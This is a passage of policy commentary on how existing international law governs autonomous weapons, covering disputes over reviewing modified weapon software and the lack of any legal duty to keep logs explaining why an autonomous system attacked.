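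But the defenders of existing law don't agree on what it requires. In September the American delegate, whose government opposes a treaty mandate, told the other states that the group needed more time to work out how the existing rules apply to these weapons, and when and how states should review modified ones. An army that updates its recognition software every month needs to know now when and how to review those changes.

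Existing law also regulates results much more than the steps that produce or prove them. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks, but it doesn't specify how many trials a weapon needs, how long a drone may search or what data it must save. When a person aims and fires a weapon, investigators can ask them what they saw and why they fired. After a fully autonomous attack, there may be nobody who can answer. Without a duty to keep a log, an army can lawfully field a weapon that leaves no record of why it attacked.
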